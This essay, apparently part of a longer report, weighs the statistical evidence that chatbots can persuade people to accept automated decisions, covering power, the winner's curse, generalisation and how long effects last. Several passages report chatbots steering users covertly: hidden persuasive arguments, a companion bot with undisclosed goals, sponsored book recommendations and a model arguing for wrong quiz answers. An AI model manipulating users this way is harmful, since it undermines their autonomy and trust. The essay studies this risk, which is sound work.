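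One-person trials work best when a treatment acts quickly and wears off quickly. If it wears off slowly, its effect may still be present when the next treatment begins, a problem called *carryover*. Doctors can leave a gap between treatments, but a gap is less useful after persuasion, which can fade slowly and unpredictably. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month.

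The obvious solution is to use a new topic each time. Caddy could have listed 46 decisions that a machine might make, such as setting parking fines, allocating school places and approving mortgages. Before the first chat, she would fix the rating questions and rate each decision from 0 to 100. A computer would choose at random whether ChatGPT argued for or against automating each decision. She would rate each decision again after its chat and once more a month later, without looking at her earlier answers. The result would be her average change on the "for" topics minus her average change on the "against" topics.

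Suppose her ratings typically vary by about 12 points from one topic to the next for reasons unrelated to the side ChatGPT takes. With 23 topics on each side, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the two sides. At nine minutes each, the 46 chats would take about seven hours. To detect a 3-point gap, she would need about 250 topics on each side, or 75 hours, and would run out of decisions to discuss long before then. *Why the Single-N Design Should Be the Default in Affective Neuroscience* makes the same point about brain studies, that with few repetitions researchers can't easily distinguish a real effect on one person from random error.

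This design would have been much better than one chat, but it has a weakness that more topics can't fix. An argument that software is fairer than a tired official applies to both parking fines and school places. If it persuades Caddy on Monday, she may rate automated school places more highly on Tuesday even if ChatGPT is now arguing against them. The two sets of ratings would move together, and the trial would underestimate the effect. She could avoid this by choosing unrelated topics, but then she would be testing how easily ChatGPT persuades her in general. She has only one overall opinion of automated decisions, so ChatGPT can make a first attempt to change it only once.

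She also couldn't avoid knowing which side ChatGPT was taking. Konigorski and colleagues point out that a trial without blinding can still give a fair estimate of the combined effect of the treatment and the participant's knowledge of it. That is acceptable if we want to know how she responds to a chatbot openly trying to persuade her. To keep her wish for a good story from biasing the results, she could write a short explanation of her view after each chat and have someone who hasn't seen the conversation rate it.

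Tests of models avoid some of these difficulties. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) challenged ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on three false claims about climate change, using three kinds of pressure for each claim, for a total of 27 conversations. A model in a fresh chat with memory turned off retains nothing from the last conversation, so there is no carryover. One person can therefore learn a fair amount about how models behave under pressure, though much less about how people do.

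### When one person is enough

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend experiments that test a few people very thoroughly. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself to discover how memories fade, and Gustav Fechner tested mostly himself to work out how sensations grow with the strength of a stimulus. Both ran vast numbers of trials, and their results have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little admit that these are the successes people remember, and that plenty of other small studies found nothing lasting. They claim only that it is possible to make a precise discovery by testing one person.

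They also say researchers need more people when the aim is to estimate something about a population, when observing a person changes the thing observed, or when each person can supply only a little data. All three apply to persuasion about automated decisions. A regulator wants to know how many people a chatbot would persuade, and asking someone for an opinion can change it. Most people also have only a few opinions on the subject, whereas Ebbinghaus could keep testing his own forgetting by learning new lists.

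Even a perfect trial of Caddy would therefore show only how Caddy responds. Konigorski and colleagues recommend combining many such trials to estimate the average response and see how much people differ, but that would again require many participants.

### How many people a group experiment needs

*Power* is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number needed is roughly:

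people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ true effect)²

Suppose people rate their agreement that software should decide benefit claims, and a chatbot raises the average rating by 3 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment needs 15.7 × (25/3)², or about 1,090 people in each group.

Asking for a first rating greatly reduces the number of people needed. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the first rating accounts for 64% of the variation in the final one (0.8² = 0.64). Only 36% is left to obscure the effect, so about 390 people per group are enough.

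Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people, because the formula squares the ratio. A 10-point effect, about as large as those of the better conversations in the UK experiments, takes about 98 people per group, or 35 with the first rating. Small experiments are therefore sometimes large enough, but nobody knows how large the effect of arguing for automated decisions is, and an experiment sized for a 10-point effect will probably miss a 3-point one.

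### Why a significant result from a small group is usually too big

A small experiment can miss a real effect, or detect it but give a badly wrong estimate of its size. With 25 people per group and no first rating, chance alone often produces differences of several points, so a difference must be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 3 points, any significant result will overstate it more than fourfold.

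The next table shows how this changes with the size of the groups, for the same 3-point effect and standard deviation of 25.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average overstatement when significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 7% | 14 points | 5.6 times |
| 100 | 14% | 7 points | 2.9 times |
| 400 | 40% | 3.5 points | 1.6 times |
| 1,090 | 80% | 2.1 points | 1.1 times |

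Suppose 100 teams each run the experiment with 25 people per group. About seven get a significant result, and they report an average difference of about 17 points. About one of the seven finds that the chatbot made people less favorable to automated decisions. If the other 93 teams never publish, readers of the literature will conclude that chatbots have a very large effect on this opinion.

When a study has low power, its significant results tend to overstate the effect, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them point in the wrong direction. Real trials have this problem too. The median power of the trials examined in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal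 for shrinkage* (2020) was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

When a study is too small to have much chance of detecting an effect, a statistically significant result can greatly overstate that effect. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses the fallacy of assuming instead that the effect must be strong because a small study detected it, which Loken and Gelman named "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". In the paper's example, there are 33 people per group and the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations. The measured effect has to be at least about 0.49 to be significant, so any significant result is more than twice the true effect.

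The error can then carry over to the next experiment. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that researchers often use pilot studies, which tend to have very low power, to decide how large the main trial should be. A team that believed the 17-point result would calculate that it needed only 34 people per group. If the true effect were 3 points, an experiment of that size would have about an 8% chance of detecting it. If the team found nothing, people might conclude that the chatbot had stopped working or that the first team had made a mistake.

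The exaggeration comes from selecting only the significant results. If all 100 teams published, their average would be close to 3 points, even though each estimate was very imprecise. A small study published regardless of its result is therefore more useful than its size suggests, especially if someone later combines it with others.

### Twenty-five people and a median of zero

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) is a small study that found almost nothing. Its 25 participants had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the election. Fifteen had a three-round conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to make them reconsider. The other ten had a similar conversation about the best genre of music. The subject has little to do with automated decisions, but the study's size is typical of student projects and early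 trials.

The median change in confidence was zero in both groups, but the election group's median would still have been zero if seven of its 15 members had each dropped by 10 points. The group's average confidence went from 81.7 to 81.9 on a scale from 1 to 100. A few people changed a lot, including one whose confidence fell by 40 points and one whose confidence rose by 20, so the margin of error on the average change is about 8 points either way.

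Conway's result is therefore compatible with a chatbot that lowers confidence by 5 points or one that raises it by 5, but it counts against a very large effect. In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, which would have been a fall of about 16 points for Conway's participants. Conway can reasonably say that his chatbot did worse than theirs. But 15 people are far too few to support his broader conclusion that brief rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in mistrust or partisan identity.

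The music group doesn't help much, because its members rated their confidence in their favourite genre and not in election fraud, so the study can't measure a persuasive effect. The music lovers also started at an average of 97.7 out of 100, which left almost no room for their confidence to rise.

The chatbot also argued weakly, which more participants wouldn't have fixed. Several people complained that it gave them no evidence, and one wrote that it "only asked me questions". Conway blames this on the unpredictability of language models, and the chatbot did ignore some of his instructions. But he had also told it to focus on open-ended questions with people who strongly believed in fraud, and to save clear, evidence-based points for people with moderate beliefs. It was supposed to introduce evidence gently in the second round. Since giving facts worked better than encouraging people to talk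 about their views in the UK experiments, a study of 2,500 people with these instructions might have found a small effect too.

One person can also change the average a lot in a group this small. In the election group, willingness to reconsider rose by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Three people accounted for the whole increase, and one of them went up by four points. Without that person, the average rise would have been 0.14 points.

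The same is true of trust in AI, the measure most relevant to automated decisions. It rose by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after the music chats and by 0.2 after the election chats. With groups this small, the half-point gap could easily be due to chance, though a chatbot may well lose some goodwill by arguing with people about politics.

A single change from before to after doesn't show that the person whose confidence fell by 40 points is easy to persuade. They might have misread the question or been in an unusual mood. Konigorski and colleagues note that people who appear to respond to a treatment the first time often don't respond the second time. Asking this person what the chatbot got right might still be useful.

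### Twenty-two people and a chatbot called Day

A small study can be valuable when its purpose isn't to estimate an effect. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 people talk to it over about a month. On average, they exchanged 168 messages with it over 3.4 hours of conversation. Day had one of two hidden strategies, either to keep digging into a subject or to get "bored" and change it. In interviews afterwards, participants reviewed their own messages, read extracts from other people's chats, and finally saw Day's strategy, its goals and the psychological profile it had written of them.

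Half of the 22 participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. One felt pushed and wanted time to pause. Twelve acted on something Day suggested. One man took his girlfriend to a bookshop, and others stopped to meditate in the middle of a chat. These are cases of reliance, although the stakes were low.

The figure of 12 out of 22 doesn't show that most users do what a chatbot tells them. Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 76%. Yun and colleagues recruited people through the contacts of earlier participants, whose average age was 24, and many were students or worked with technology. The study had no control group, so it can't show how often a friend's suggestion or a line in a magazine would have sent someone to a bookshop. The study setting also affected how people talked. One participant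 said she shared more about herself than she normally would with an AI because she knew the research was about values.

The study can't compare Day's two strategies either, because the strategy people got depended on the date. Day explored topics in depth until 22 July, changed the subject often for the next month, and then returned to the first strategy. Most participants encountered both, but by the time the strategy changed, they also knew Day better and may have been tired of it. Yun and colleagues say they weren't trying to compare the strategies' effectiveness.

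The interviews are valuable because participants explained their reactions. A rating could have shown that one participant trusted Day less after seeing its hidden goals, but not that she now thought of it as the "mastermind" of their conversations. Another said the goals didn't matter, since nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use it. A third liked the design but would rather not have known about it, because he would keep looking for hooks in everything Day wrote.

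These reactions suggest that some people would ignore a disclosure like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, and others would choose not to read it. A company that disclosed its chatbot's aims behind an optional link could therefore be honest and still protect few of its users.

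## Whether laboratory results carry over to other people, models and settings

A bigger sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't make the people in a study more like everyone else. Suppose a chatbot argues that software should decide benefit claims, and raises agreement by 8 points among paid survey-takers but by only 4 among benefit claimants. A study of 100,000 paid survey-takers would give an estimate very close to 8 points, twice the effect among claimants.

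A result *generalises* if it also holds for people, topics, models or settings that researchers didn't test. Most differences between these experiments and ordinary life probably make persuasion look stronger than it would be. The main exception is that published experiments usually test older models than the ones people use.

### Who takes part

Most participants come from websites such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They are used to following instructions and are paid for finishing the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chats with Prolific participants to chats with people who had clicked on an advert. The Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage.

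Velez and colleagues also ran similar conversations with two groups. In a pilot on Prolific, one openly persuasive chat about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. In the main experiment, the opinions of voters recruited by email from electoral rolls moved by 0.36. The type of participant may explain some of the difference, but the voters had also answered a question about basic income almost every week for about three months, which may have made their opinions firmer.

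Even those voters were unusual. The researchers invited 4.97 million people, and fewer than one in 1,000 (4,423) enrolled. People who volunteer to use a new chatbot for months are probably more open to AI than most people, so I expect the general public to be harder to persuade to rely more on automated decisions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. This is some evidence that the result holds across ages and political views, but every subgroup consisted of people who had agreed to a paid conversation. Country may matter too, since participants in India more readily acted on what they had heard than those in the UK and the US.

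### Getting someone's attention

Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone to start talking. Chen and colleagues measured how hard this is by paying for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a political chatbot. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two.

In the researchers' survey experiment, about 5 percentage points of extra support remained a month after a conversation, so they estimated that it would take about 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

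| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advert with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The researchers estimated that an ordinary campaign video would cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But they assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

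The response to the adverts is therefore more informative than the prices. Paying people doesn't solve the problem of scale either, because Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

Simon cites these costs in his September 2026 article, where he argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these two difficulties to limit what persuasive models can do for the foreseeable future.

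Usage figures support him on politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

### When the user has already asked

Simon's argument is less convincing for automated decisions, because people already bring their decisions to chatbots. If the saver asks which fund to buy, the chatbot can suggest an app that will choose for her. It already has her attention, and it can make the case for relying on the app as part of answering her question.

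*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of influence in a shopping task. Participants chose a book, in most groups with a chatbot's help, and could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Few people had much at stake, but the result suggests that learning about the steering after making a choice often doesn't undo its effect.

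This reply to Simon works better for reliance than for acceptance. A question about funds gives a chatbot a natural opening to recommend an investment app, but not to argue that software should decide benefit claims. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it is connected to everyday conversations about work and money, but their chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and they had to add economic news and suggested questions to the platform to reach even that rate.

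The third of participants whose earlier chats had the most openings didn't change their opinions detectably more than the third with the fewest, even though they had more persuasive conversations on average (1.87 compared with 0.78). The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

A chatbot arguing that people should rely on AI would mostly reach those who already trust chatbots to some extent. It could still persuade them to go from taking advice to handing over the decision, which would be a large change for some of them.

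A company would also risk annoying its customers. Participants who received the hidden arguments about basic income were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. An offer to take over a task might bother customers less, because it would look like ordinary help.

People's limited attention is a good reason to expect small effects on their opinions about automation in general, but it gives little reason to expect small effects on whether they follow a recommendation they asked for.

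### One conversation and months of use

Most experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation. Sheen's master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed participants for longer. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated the idea of legal kidney sales from 1 to 9. Most then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for legal sales, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own views. Sheen asked everyone to rate the idea again after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

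Among those who returned after eighteen weeks, the average rating had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 in the chatbot groups and gone from 3.61 to 3.57 in the control group. Sheen concludes that the chatbot produced lasting change, because the rise was statistically significant and the control group hadn't changed.

But the persuasive effect is the difference between those two changes, which is 0.36 points. It wasn't significant at seven or eighteen weeks. The margin of error at eighteen weeks runs from about −0.1 to 0.85, so the effect may have lasted or disappeared. Only 350 people remained by then, 85 of them in the control group.

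In a second experiment, 867 people discussed either kidney sales or free trade, with GPT-4o as the chatbot. Sheen expected opinions on free trade to be harder to change because people had thought about it more, but found no detectable difference between the topics. This experiment lasted only a week, by which time the chatbot groups no longer differed detectably from the control group.

Larger studies show more clearly how persuasion fades. In Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect on immigration opinions remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the effect in their study remained after five to ten months. A rating taken straight after a chat therefore overstates the chat's lasting effect.

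Months of daily use could still have a large effect, because the effects of repeated conversations could add up. Suppose each conversation raises the saver's acceptance of automated decisions by 7 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total would be 7 points after the first, 9.8 after the second and 10.9 after the third, and would level off just under 12. With one a day, the same calculation levels off at about 233 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

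The effects can't keep adding up like that, but an experiment with one conversation can't show where they stop. People might tire of an argument after the third repetition. They might also grow familiar with the chatbot and question it less.

Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment on basic income showed no sign that persuasive effects built up over time. However, participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment provides little evidence about daily persuasion.

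Months of use also give people first-hand experience of the machine. Average trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks, before any hidden arguments began, though there was no comparison group for that rise. Experience can also reduce trust, as it did for the quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for wrong answers. A year of good or bad recommendations would probably matter more to the saver than anything the chatbot said about automation on the first day.

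### How much results vary between studies

It would be safer to apply existing results to a new topic if every study found about the same thing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, to check whether they do.

On average, models did better than the people or human-written messages they were compared with by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models may still have persuaded people, but about as well as the human alternatives did.

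The results varied a lot around that average, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that in another study of this kind, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 standard deviations in the humans' favour to 0.3 in the model's.

Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible *moderators*, or features of a study that make its effect larger or smaller: the model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None made a significant difference by itself, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the real variation in effects between studies.

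I wouldn't put much weight on that 82%. The analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, which makes it easy to fit patterns that are just chance, and the researchers warn about this overfitting. The analysis also implied that, after accounting for the other features, models from the GPT-3 generation were more persuasive than those from the GPT-4 generation, which is hard to believe.

The studies also measured different things. Some measured how convincing a message seemed, and only one, a quiz, recorded what people did. The topics were mostly politics and health, and most participants were American. So we can't use the average to estimate how well a model would argue for automated benefit decisions, and the spread in results is a reason not to rely on a figure from any one study.

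### Old results and new models

The newest model in that meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Results like these go out of date quickly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people.

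The newer chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. They also did better on the minimum wage, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from the 2025 study.

A negative result from an old model is weak evidence about what a new one can do. A positive result is stronger evidence, since a newer model can usually do what an older one did. But it may not carry over, because a company can train its next model to present both sides or refuse to persuade.

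Techniques don't always carry over between models either. In the second experiment, the researchers told some models simply to persuade and others to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the UK political experiments. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the share of people on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
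| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was much less persuasive when told to use facts, and the older GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop in the first experiment. Some of the other differences could be due to chance, but the UK finding that facts persuade best now looks less like a general rule. Arguing for automation with error rates and waiting times might work for Claude but make GPT-5 less convincing.

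Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the chatbot's tactics in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, while citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. The chatbot may have suggested action more often to people who were already agreeing with it, so this doesn't show that the suggestions changed people's opinions.

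### Checking one claim

We can judge how well a study supports the claim that "a chatbot can make people accept automated benefit decisions" by comparing the study's population, topic, model, setting and outcome with those in the claim. The first row below describes an ideal match, and the other rows describe the closest evidence.

| Evidence | Population | Topic | Model | Setting | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
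| Ideal match | The public, including claimants | Software deciding benefit claims | A chatbot people use now | Ordinary, unpaid use | Acceptance weeks later, against a control group |
| Comments read by Mechanical Turk workers | US online workers in 2023 | Eight public decisions, including food stamps | None | Paid reading task | Acceptance several days later |
| Descriptions of AI in government | UK adults | Tax, benefits and bail | None | Survey | Trust, sense of control and wish for more or less AI |
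| UK political conversations | UK adults on Prolific | 707 political issues | 19 models, up to early 2025 | Paid chat | Opinions at once, some after a month |
| Hidden arguments over eight weeks | US voters | Basic income | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Near-ordinary use, with payment | Opinions over eight weeks |

The Mechanical Turk experiment is the closest match in topic and outcome, but its participants didn't talk to a chatbot. People in the UK study did, though the conversations were about politics. Together, the two studies make it plausible that language models can persuade people to rely more on automated decisions, as long as chatbots are about as persuasive on that subject as they are on politics.

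Most people who read a description of AI in government that mentioned a risk wanted the state to use less AI, which is a reason for caution about applying other results to this topic. The eight-week experiment comes closest to the setting in question, and its occasional brief arguments had a tiny effect.

There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot could make some paid volunteers more favourable to automated decisions for a few days, but only weak evidence that chatbots will change the public's view through ordinary use.

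None of these studies focused on people whose own benefit claims were at stake, and it is hard to guess which way a personal stake would change the result. Someone who has waited nine weeks for a decision might welcome a faster machine, while someone whose claim a machine has just rejected might not care how accurate it is on average.
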